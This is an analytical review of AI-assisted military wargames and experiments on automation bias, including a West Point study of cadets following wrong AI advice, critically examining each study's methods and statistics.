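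A team of students and instructors built the game in a little over a week, according to the official article *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026). The adjudicator was an AI agent on Vantage, an Army data platform from Palantir. It had a context window of 128,000 tokens, the limit on how much text it could take in at once. The team gave it the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of the odds that a missile destroys its target.

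The two-hour student block taught officers to write precise prompts, such as an instruction to use the missile tables when calculating losses, and to override the output when it was wrong. According to the organisers, instructors had formal training the week before on arranging the reference material and reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Hauck describes a single two-hour course for students and faculty. Both accounts could be right if the instructors attended both sessions.

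The students also had help during the game from the people who built the agent. One student, Captain Regina Ebell, told Hauck that her most valuable lesson was "you don't just ask one question and accept the first answer." But she had spent days testing and refining prompts, so her experience is weak evidence of what the other students learned in two hours.

### One turn

Each turn began with a spreadsheet called a synchronization matrix, which sets out what every unit will do and when. The first column followed a fixed format of phase, map square, unit, task and purpose. An invented example is "Phase 2, square D7, destroyer squadron, escort tankers, keep fuel moving". The format included map squares because language models reason poorly about space.

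One officer submitted the rows with a short prompt. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words covering the fighting, each side's losses, new positions, remaining fuel and supplies, and intelligence findings. It also suggested which questions the commander needed answered next. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds to ask the model for clarification or tell it to recalculate. They corrected what they thought was wrong and started the next turn. A full turn took 15 to 25 minutes on average.

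The huddle was too short for anyone to read the whole reply. At 300 words a minute, 1,000 words take more than three minutes, so officers must have read it beforehand or divided it among themselves. The organisers count 100 to 200 pieces of data in each turn. If a group of 16 split 200 of them evenly in a 90-second huddle, each officer would have about seven seconds per piece, which is long enough to notice that a ship has moved to the wrong ocean but too short to recalculate a fuel figure.

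### What the officers corrected

The officers intervened repeatedly, according to the organisers. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the size of enemy missile salvos. They added the effects of cyberattacks and enforced a rule that supply sites could not move without an order. When the game became too long for the model's context window, they gave the model a fresh summary of the situation. They also compared predicted losses with the missile tables, which put the chance of destroying a target between 10% and 38%.

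The salvo error shows why the tables were not a sufficient check. Suppose each missile has a 25% chance of a hit. If the model assumes the enemy will fire 20 missiles, it should report about five hits, but if the enemy would really fire 40, it should report about ten. An officer who checks the 25% against the table will find nothing wrong. Catching the error requires knowing how the enemy fights, which these officers learned more from their careers and the scenario than from a lesson on prompting.

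In the sixth turn, the model also identified an upcoming fuel shortage at an intermediate base, which the officers planning supplies had missed. A staff that had learned only to distrust the model might have dismissed this warning.

The organisers published no count of the corrections and no list of the errors that officers missed. They also report no case of officers changing a correct result. We therefore know that these officers did not accept everything, but not whether they rejected the right things. We also can't tell how much the two hours of training contributed, because there was no untrained group using the same tool.

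### Nine turns and 40% more risks

The organisers claim that AI increased throughput fivefold. They write that in under three hours both groups completed nine full turns "in total", plus a short excursion about chemical, biological or nuclear contamination of a supply hub. Conventional teams finished at most two turns in the same period, and many finished only one. Hauck gives a different baseline for a conventional game, about two turns per exercise day.

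"In total" could mean several things.

| How the nine turns came about | Turns per game | Gain over a team with two turns | Gain over a team with one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate games, nine turns between them | 4.5 | 2.25 times | 4.5 times |
| One joint game with all 32 officers | 9 | 4.5 times | 9 times |
| Two separate games of nine turns each | 9 | 4.5 times | 9 times |

On the first reading, the fivefold claim fails. Each group would have averaged 4.5 turns, so the conventional teams would have had to average 0.9, less than one turn. The claim holds if a single game ran to nine turns and the conventional teams averaged 1.8.

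The two groups quite likely played one joint game of nine turns. At 20 minutes each, nine consecutive turns take three hours, while four or five take about an hour and a half and leave the rest of the session unexplained. The Army's photo caption also describes the two groups reviewing the model's output together. A joint game would have had 32 players, perhaps twice as many as a conventional team, so the speed gain would be real but partly due to the extra people. None of these figures includes the week spent building the agent, which matters less each time the college reuses it.

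The organisers go further and equate the nine turns with 900 conventional ones, because the model ran "hundreds" of Monte Carlo iterations within each turn. A Monte Carlo method repeats a calculation many times with random draws to see how much the result varies. Repeating a turn a hundred times shows how much chance affects the result, but every repetition uses the same assumptions, so a salvo that is too small in one run is too small in all of them. The organisers also do not explain whether separate software made the random draws or the language model wrote the percentages itself. If the model wrote them, it may not have repeated any calculation.

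They also claim that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative ways the operation could develop). They do not explain who counted them, whether the counters knew which groups had used AI, or how they treated duplicates and false alarms. More turns should reveal more risks with or without AI, so it is unclear how much of the 40% came from the model and how much from playing more turns. If nine turns produced 1.4 times as many risks as two turns, each AI-enabled turn produced about a third as many as a conventional one. That could be because the most obvious risks appear early.

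The organisers want AI-enabled wargaming to become the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. They also recommend that every mid-career officer learn to validate and override AI output quickly, but do not propose a pass mark.

### When the staff's doubt was the problem

Another wargame at the college tested how much detail belongs in a prompt. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students report that a prompt listing every friendly action consistently skewed results towards friendly forces, and that people often had to step in. They then ran two agents side by side on a second plan. They judged that the agent whose prompt gave only the main effort and key tasks produced more realistic results.

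This complicates the lesson on prompting. Officers who learn to write thorough prompts might make the model more biased, perhaps because a long list of friendly actions leaves the enemy's side less detailed by comparison. The November game also used a detailed matrix of friendly actions, and its officers had to correct results that were too optimistic, though nobody has tested whether the matrix was the cause.

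In the third turn of this second game, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion at 75% of its combat power and reduced the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this far too good. Asked for its reasoning, the model produced an explanation based on full support from aircraft and artillery, whereas the officers had assumed that this support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

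| Support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and artillery both effective | 75% |
| Artillery effective, close air support marginal | 70% |
| Close air support effective, artillery marginal | 65% |
| Both marginal | 55% |

The reruns showed that the result depended on an assumption the officers had overlooked, and an officer who had overridden the 75% figure on instinct might have made the game worse. The three writers conclude that the reruns also proved the model's logic sound, but all four figures came from the same model. If it gave artillery too much effect, it would do so in every run, and the table would look just as sensible. To test the logic, someone needed to work out at least one result by hand from the doctrinal tables.

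### The NATO experiment at Stavanger

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises for the alliance's headquarters, played its first AI-enabled wargame on 28 November 2025. The game was called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, after the Russian word for the muddy season. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the experiment covered four jobs for a language model: applying the rules, helping players, commanding a side and writing scenarios.

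In the first phase, AI played the whole game without people. It gave a coherent account of the campaign but made critical procedural errors. In the second phase, people joined in, and the model was good at teaching the rules but poor at applying them accurately. This could mislead new players, who may reasonably expect a model that explains a rule correctly to follow it.

Before the third phase, the centre rewrote the rules in structured formats. It has not published them, but an invented example would be a rule that vehicles in mud move at half speed unless they are on a road. A structured version would have separate entries for terrain, road and speed, and the model would have to fill in each one before moving a vehicle. The model then followed the rules significantly better, and its adjudications became clearer.

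The centre gives no error rates, so the size of this improvement is unknown. Players may also have become more practised by the third phase. But the centre describes a change to the tool's inputs and reports no training of users to catch bad rulings. Changing the inputs may be the better remedy for procedural errors, because players don't have to check a rule that the model applies correctly, just as a working IFF set would have spared the Patriot crew a decision.

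### "The machine said it was okay"

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) of the US Army War College, a school for senior officers, describe the clearest case of over-reliance on AI in a planning game. On 18 July 2025, in a game about the Pacific, one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it.

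About 30 minutes into play, the players realised the plan would not work. One of them defended it anyway, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team lost time and nearly lost the game. This was a commission error that continued after they saw the evidence against the recommendation.

College staff had already found some of Donovan's faults in a game that May. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at figures such as movement times instead of calculating them, handled geography badly, and did not reliably remember earlier exchanges. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report whether anyone told the July players about these faults, so the case could show either that a warning was not enough or what can happen without one.

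On 1 July, Army strategists studying at the college wrote US policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise with one system can't establish that, particularly as neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. The exercise is relevant to training because the facilitator noticed the gap and the students didn't, and few staffs at war have a facilitator.

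Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They recommend that planners think about a problem before giving it to the model, see model failures in their training, and stop using AI when they no longer understand their own plan. The last rule could be hard to follow, because people who have lost track of a plan may not realise it.

In 2024–25, a few students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College used a language model in four planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) combined the students' survey answers with the vendor's usage data. Most students struggled to get useful output without more experience. They used the model most in the early stages of planning, and more often outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when planning supplies than when planning artillery. This was sensible because he needed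 basic knowledge about supplies, but he was also less able to notice mistakes there. Chapa and Cantu want staffs to compare their work with AI output at fixed points. This would increase use, but their data don't show whether it would improve decisions.

### More plans than people can check

The US Air Force has compared people with planning software in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude describing subtle errors, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather.

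Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon). In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Among 6,000 solutions, that would cut the number of invalid ones from 1,800 to fewer than 600. Reviewing all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. Training can't solve that problem, so the staff needs software that discards most of the bad plans first.

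The machines did better in the third experiment. The best of six tools produced plans that were 97% viable, against 48% for the human staff, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, cautioned that the problems were deliberately unfamiliar, the people were under time pressure, and the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted all the data beforehand. He considered none of the six tools ready for operational use.

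People who write a workable plan only half the time may not reliably recognise an unworkable machine plan, although judging a plan is often easier than writing one. The published results compare the plans but do not include the number of bad machine plans that the staff rejected.

Two other comparisons also scored the product. In one, described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 student officers took about five hours to analyse a mission, while two colleagues with AI took two. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. A mistake that both teams made would count as agreement on that scale. The AI team spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating products, and the paper lists no separate time for checking.

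At a NATO mountain-warfare game in Slovenia in September 2025, players fought the same historical battle with and without AI. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports better campaign results with AI. If the AI game always came second, the players may have done better partly because they had already practiced the battle. Having half of them start with AI would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI.

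### GenWar and other tools

Newer wargaming tools are designed to avoid some of these faults by leaving the calculations to other software. In GenWar Sim, a version of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's GenWar, users type questions into a chat window and a physics-based simulation calculates the results. The laboratory's *Generative Wargaming* promises games in days instead of months and adjudication that people can trace. Such a simulation would not guess at a movement time as Donovan did, but it can still answer the wrong question, for example if the model turns "two ships guard the strait" into one ship in the wrong place. The laboratory designed the chat window for users without technical backgrounds, who would need to learn to check the inputs before relying on the simulation's results.

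GenWar also has AI advisers and adversary leaders for senior officials' discussion games. An AI adversary's play is hard to judge as right or wrong. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés, and the attachés and outside experts on Russia judged whether its behaviour was plausible. Their ratings do not measure whether players learned false lessons from it. Whether players learn false lessons will also be a question for the tournament described in Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (2026), in which service members are to fight an AI opponent and then review their games with a language model.

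The Air Force's WarMatrix may be the most useful of these tools for studying reliance on AI. The service first used it in a two-week game with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that WarMatrix records key decisions, evidence and analytical results. If those records include what the AI recommended and what people did with it, researchers could count overrides without watching every table.

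### Measuring reliance in a wargame

Most of these trials measured speed or the quality of the final plan. Both can improve while users become less critical, because a better tool produces better plans even for people who accept all its outputs. To show that training worked, organisers need a comparison like the one suggested earlier for a Marine Corps Maven course, in which trained and untrained staffs receive the same right and wrong outputs.

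A live model can't guarantee this, since it may make a mistake with one group but not another. The organisers could instead save a set of model replies and alter some of them. They could take ideas for suitable material from the November game.

| Reply shown to the staff | Desired response | Error if the staff fails |
|---|---|---|
| Losses calculated from half the enemy's missiles | Reject and recalculate | Commission error |
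| A fuel table with the shortage warning removed | Find the shortage anyway | Omission error |
| A correct but surprising result | Check it, then accept it | Algorithm aversion |
| A correct and unsurprising result | Accept it without much delay | Time lost, or algorithm aversion |

Each officer should record a verdict before the group discussion, and the group should record another after it. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether the officers caught an error by discussing it or persuaded someone to drop a correct objection. The organisers would also have to return all groups to the same situation after each turn, because a group that missed a fuel shortage in turn two would otherwise face different problems from the other groups by turn four.

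Players who expect planted errors will search harder than they would at work. Organisers can reduce this effect by keeping the errors rare. Nine turns with 100 to 200 pieces of data each contain 900 to 1,800 pieces in total, so ten planted errors would affect about 1% or less. The organisers should reveal the errors afterwards so that players don't leave believing false data, such as a wrong fuel figure.

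The comparison also needs more groups than the college had in November. Officers in a group influence each other, so the two groups of 16 count as two observations at most, and as one if they played together. Suppose untrained groups catch five of ten planted errors on average, trained groups catch seven, and groups within each condition typically differ from their average by two. The study would then need 17 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. That would take 544 officers in groups of 16, or 136 in teams of four, which is slightly more than the 130 students who took the college's AI elective.

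## The West Point experiment on over-reliance

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how often people accept wrong recommendations by planting errors in the advice given to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which educates future Army officers. The wargames at Fort Leavenworth and Stavanger did not show this because their organisers planted no errors. The cadets identified aircraft with the help of advice that was wrong about half the time. They followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as 702 young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers think military education and training probably helped, but the experiment did not train anyone, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

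### One round of the task

Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder.

A cadet might look at an aircraft for ten seconds and answer "enemy". The cadet then reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as friendly, and that the algorithm has "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". After seeing a reminder of the first answer, the cadet gives a final one, either keeping "enemy" or changing to "friendly".

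The researchers randomly varied three features of the message, making eight versions: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training or was still going through them, and whether it was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer became final.

The harder rounds allowed only seven seconds and could hide one of the three features completely, so participants could not always find the answer by looking carefully. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds. This is fair in a study of over-reliance, because it is hard to blame people for following advice they can't check. But it leaves out cases like the officer who receives Maven's ranked list of aircraft and can't verify the ranking by looking at it.

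The experiment also could not detect omission errors, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so nobody could miss something because the aid had failed to flag it. The study's term "automation bias" therefore covers only commission errors.

### The earlier study of 9,000 adults

The task came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who knew nothing would distrust it, people who knew a little would overestimate their understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted.

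Each participant received an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on two quiz questions, exposure to AI through news or work, and experience with programming and AI-based products. Among people advised by the algorithm, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% at the lowest score, 25% in the middle and 16% at the highest. Measured against familiarity with AI alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

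This curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so many changes were improvements, and a person who rarely changes may have good judgement or may just be stubborn. The study's appendix has better evidence of calibration, from people who had done badly during practice. Among their changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, the share that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

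There is little data at the top of the curve. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and nobody's background score was above about 0.9, so the 16% predicted for a score of 1 is extrapolated.

The published statistical model gives the rest of the curve. It predicts log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of changing an answer to the chance of keeping it. For a background score *x*, the log-odds differ from those at a score of zero by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*². This difference is largest at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

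| AI background score | Who had it | Predicted chance of changing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with the least AI background | 20% |
| 0.25 | The 702 members of the public, on average | 24% |
| 0.41 | The West Point cadets, on average | 25% |
| 0.9 | Roughly the highest score in the nine countries | 19% |
| 1 | Nobody | 16% |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets started further along the curve, towards accurate calibration. But this formula puts the average cadet almost exactly at the peak, so cadets should have changed their answers slightly more often than the public, and in the experiment they did so much less often. The new study also gives more weight to the quiz questions, but this makes almost no difference, since applying the old weights to the cadets' average scores gives about 0.39.

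The raw averages fit the argument better. Without adjustment for age, country and other factors, switching peaked at a score of about 0.2 and declined after about 0.31, which would put the cadets past the peak. Whether the curve can explain their results therefore depends on whether the averages are adjusted.

### Who took part

The cadets were taking a required introductory international relations course at West Point. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 (45%) completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Half finished within 12 minutes.

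The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This group's average age was 22, about the same as the cadets'.

According to the academy, all cadets learn to work with AI responsibly, so some AI instruction appears to be mandatory. West Point also made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. The study does not report how many hours of AI instruction each cadet had received or describe any test they had to pass. Cadets needed no qualification before receiving the algorithm's advice. Their only preparation for this aid was the five practice aircraft, which everyone in the public sample also had.

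### How often they followed wrong advice

The researchers report two pairs of figures for automation bias, and the second pair is about twice as high as the first because the two pairs cover different rounds.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Rounds in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, raw | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
| Automation bias, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
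| Reported algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |

Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals they report are too large for that. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there were about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. Those figures are close to the reported 516 and 1,592, but the AI would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

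The raw percentages therefore include many rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in half the rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 opportunities (7.8%), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18%). These rates are close to the adjusted figures, so the adjusted figures are the better guide to what happens when the tool is wrong.

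The adjustment comes from a regression, a statistical model that here compares the groups while holding AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex constant. It covers 870 rounds with wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The cadets' raw result rests on only 20 errors. Cadets faced wrong AI advice in an easier round only about once each on average, so although the study can compare the groups, it can't identify which cadets were prone to over-reliance.

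### Did the cadets also reject good advice?

The cadets' responses to correct advice show whether they were discerning or merely stubborn. Kahn and colleagues expected less algorithm aversion among cadets but found nearly identical rates, which they count as evidence against their hypothesis. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

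But the aversion figure seems to measure something else. The researchers define following the advice as changing one's answer to match it. They count every other response to correct advice as aversion, even though someone who was right from the start has nothing to change. Applied literally, the rule produces these labels:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
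| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to right | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Right | Kept | Algorithm aversion |

In the last row, a cadet who correctly answers "enemy", reads that the algorithm agrees, and keeps that answer would be classified as averse to algorithms. In the third row, a cadet who makes the same mistake as the algorithm is credited with rejecting its advice.

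The counts strongly suggest that the researchers applied the rule this way. The cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 easier rounds, and the researchers recorded aversion in 229 of them. If all of these were rejected corrections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong at least 89% of the time, but they were right 77% of the time. The public's 718 cases raise the same problem.

Most of the reported aversion is therefore probably agreement. This would also explain why both groups scored about 45%. Roughly half of all advice was correct, and few people changed an answer in response to it, so almost half of all rounds counted as aversion. The finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups has the same flaw.

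Real aversion can be estimated roughly, but the estimate is fragile. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice began with a wrong answer. Cadets accepted a correction in 29 rounds (258 minus the 229 "averse" rounds), or about half of the 59. The same calculation for the public gives 78 accepted corrections out of about 382, or 20%. By this estimate, the cadets were better than the public at taking good advice, as well as at resisting bad advice.

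But if 53% of the advice the cadets received happened to be wrong instead of 50%, the 29 accepted corrections would fall to about 14. First answers under time pressure may also have been less accurate than in practice. Kahn and colleagues could settle this with their own data by counting only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. They warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

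The labels may also understate the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them. Members of the public who started with the wrong answer could agree with wrong advice without it counting as an error.

### Fewer changes of any kind

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public in every condition. The size of the difference is unclear because the study contains two sets of rates. Its descriptive tables show changes in 14% of advised rounds for cadets and 23% for the public, while the text reports 6.5% and 11.6%.

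Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Including the rounds without advice would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. Leaving out the harder rounds would not halve the rate either, since difficulty changed it by only about three percentage points in the nine-country study. The tables might include every changed answer, and the text only changes towards the advice. But then about half of the changes would be away from advice that agreed with the person's first answer, which would suggest a lot of careless clicking. In both sets of figures, though, the cadets' rate is 55% to 61% of the public's.

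The comparison with human advisers matters more for training. According to the text, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. The gap between the groups was 5.6 percentage points for AI advice and 5.0 for human advice. If lessons about AI had caused the cadets' restraint, one would expect a clearly larger gap for AI advice. The similar gaps suggest a more general cause, such as better skill at the task, more careful attention or a habit of trusting one's own observation. General military training could produce such a habit, and Kahn and colleagues mention training in both high-stakes decisions and AI.

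Cadets also responded more than the public to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as having finished extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of "justified confidence", in which trust depends on a system's proven accuracy. Trusting a tested system more is a good habit if the test record is true. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help anyone find the correct answer. A staff officer would need to know what a tool's testers had measured.

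### Why training may not explain the gap

The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public and 50% expected from guessing. The cadets may have had more practice with this sort of recognition, or may have paid more attention because the survey came from their course director.

Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an algorithm described as extensively tested. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants did not know that. Some of the public's apparent bias could therefore be a sensible response to a weak first guess.

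In the regression, practice score did not significantly predict automation bias, and the cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment. This counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because five aircraft are too few to measure skill well. Someone who only guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Adjusting for such a rough measure can remove only part of the difference in skill. In the nine-country study, which had far more data, people who got no practice aircraft right changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores.

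Selection is another possible cause. West Point chooses its students, and they choose a military career, so they may have differed from other young people before their first lesson. They are more likely to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics (59%, compared with 36% of the public) and to be men (72%, compared with 43%). The cadets who answered the email may also have been more interested in the subject than the 293 who did not finish the survey.

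The comparison also confounds nationality with military status. The cadets attend an American academy, while the public sample comes from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. Kahn and colleagues do not publish the national breakdown of the 702 people in the public sample. If the split was even, 78 were from the United States, which would leave fewer than 100 of the easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong for an all-American comparison.

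The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so by 2025 many students had used a language model and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison is still fair for three reasons. The aircraft task has not changed and requires no knowledge of technology. It is not clear that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States. And the most important difference between the groups, in their view, is West Point's training. They add that even if the public has learned somewhat more, it would still be early on the curve.

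The first reply is convincing about people's ability to recognise aircraft, but not about how they react to the words "AI algorithm". The reply about the average person doesn't fit a sample of university-educated people aged 25 or younger, who were probably among the keenest users of the new tools. Kahn and colleagues write that greater exposure since 2022 "undoubtedly" explains some of the cadets' higher AI scores. Their appeal to West Point's training assumes the effect the comparison was supposed to reveal. The time gap could also have made the cadets look worse by comparison. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, a public sample from 2025 might have followed wrong advice more often than the one from 2022.

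The regression offers little support for AI education as the cause. After controlling for group, people who knew more about AI did not show significantly less automation bias (the coefficient was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116). Knowledge may still have an effect, since the model could capture only a steady rise or fall in bias and 870 rounds may be too few to detect a modest difference.

The background score also measures little that an operator course would teach. In one quiz question, people pick out "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning" as types of AI. Other questions cover whether they can program and whether they know that products such as search engines use AI. None covers how an algorithm fails or how to check its output. West Point could have taught cadets to check advice without raising their scores much, but in that case the scores aren't evidence that its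 teaching worked.

A stronger design would have included military personnel without the training, such as new cadets tested before and after their first AI lesson. Kahn and colleagues write that they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference, and they want similar experiments with sergeants, other services and older officers. They still conclude that the results suggest education and training can reduce some of these biases, but a comparison of two existing groups cannot establish that.

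Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further, presenting a difference between groups as an effect of training and describing the aid as a chatbot, although participants never exchanged messages with it. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the findings suggest training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The average Maven user may have had a six-hour course or none at all.

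### Trust as an attitude

Kahn and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of AI. The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more cautious than the public. The study reports net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| AI is exciting | 79.5 | 61.6 |
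| AI is dangerous | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| AI is more accurate than humans, on balance | −6.9 | 26.6 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | 6.9 |

In the regression, a person's overall attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, even though these answers sound like calibrated trust. Attitudes may still matter in some circumstances. In the nine-country study, people with above-average trust in AI were more willing to change their answers for a fully tested algorithm than for one still in training, while people with less trust paid less attention to the difference.

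Most other research on military users measures only attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The survey randomly varied the technology's purpose, precision and degree of human control, along with casualties, regulations and other details. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

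Average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 in scenarios with the most civilian deaths. Officers also trusted AI more when international or American rules governed it than when no rules did. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

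The sample was small. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko reported nearly 100 high-quality responses, which yielded more than 800 ratings, and wrote that the sample did not represent the US military as a whole. The ratings were still fairly consistent. When officers saw the same scenario twice, their two answers matched 87% of the time.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. They show that officers can tell a well-designed system from a poor one on paper and don't want to hand over decisions completely. They don't show whether the same officers would reject a wrong recommendation, because the survey didn't give them any to judge. Lushenko notes that the survey also didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who insists on 95% precision in a questionnaire might still approve a mislabelled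 truck when tired.

The same limit applies to the survey in Lushenko and Robert Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and supervise it. Cadets can hold that view and still accept wrong advice when they use a particular tool.

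Conversely, Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they don't trust. A course that only asks students how much they trust AI before and after the lessons could therefore record a change in attitude even if students would still approve the same systems.

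## Experiments that trained people to resist wrong advice

In a few laboratory experiments, unlike in the West Point comparison, researchers gave similar people different preparation and then gave them all wrong advice. Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors by about a third but left their omission errors unchanged. Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors, at least at first, but had no effect on commission errors. The researchers tested people within hours of preparing them, so nobody knows how long either effect lasts. A 2025 trial with doctors and ChatGPT is closer to staff work, but it can't show the effect of training because every doctor in it had taken AI training.

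### Where an aid helps and where it misleads

*Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the late 1990s, describes a simple flight simulation. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. Students learned that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

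Skitka first compared 40 students who had the aid with 40 who did not. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | About 6 | 2.1 |
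| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

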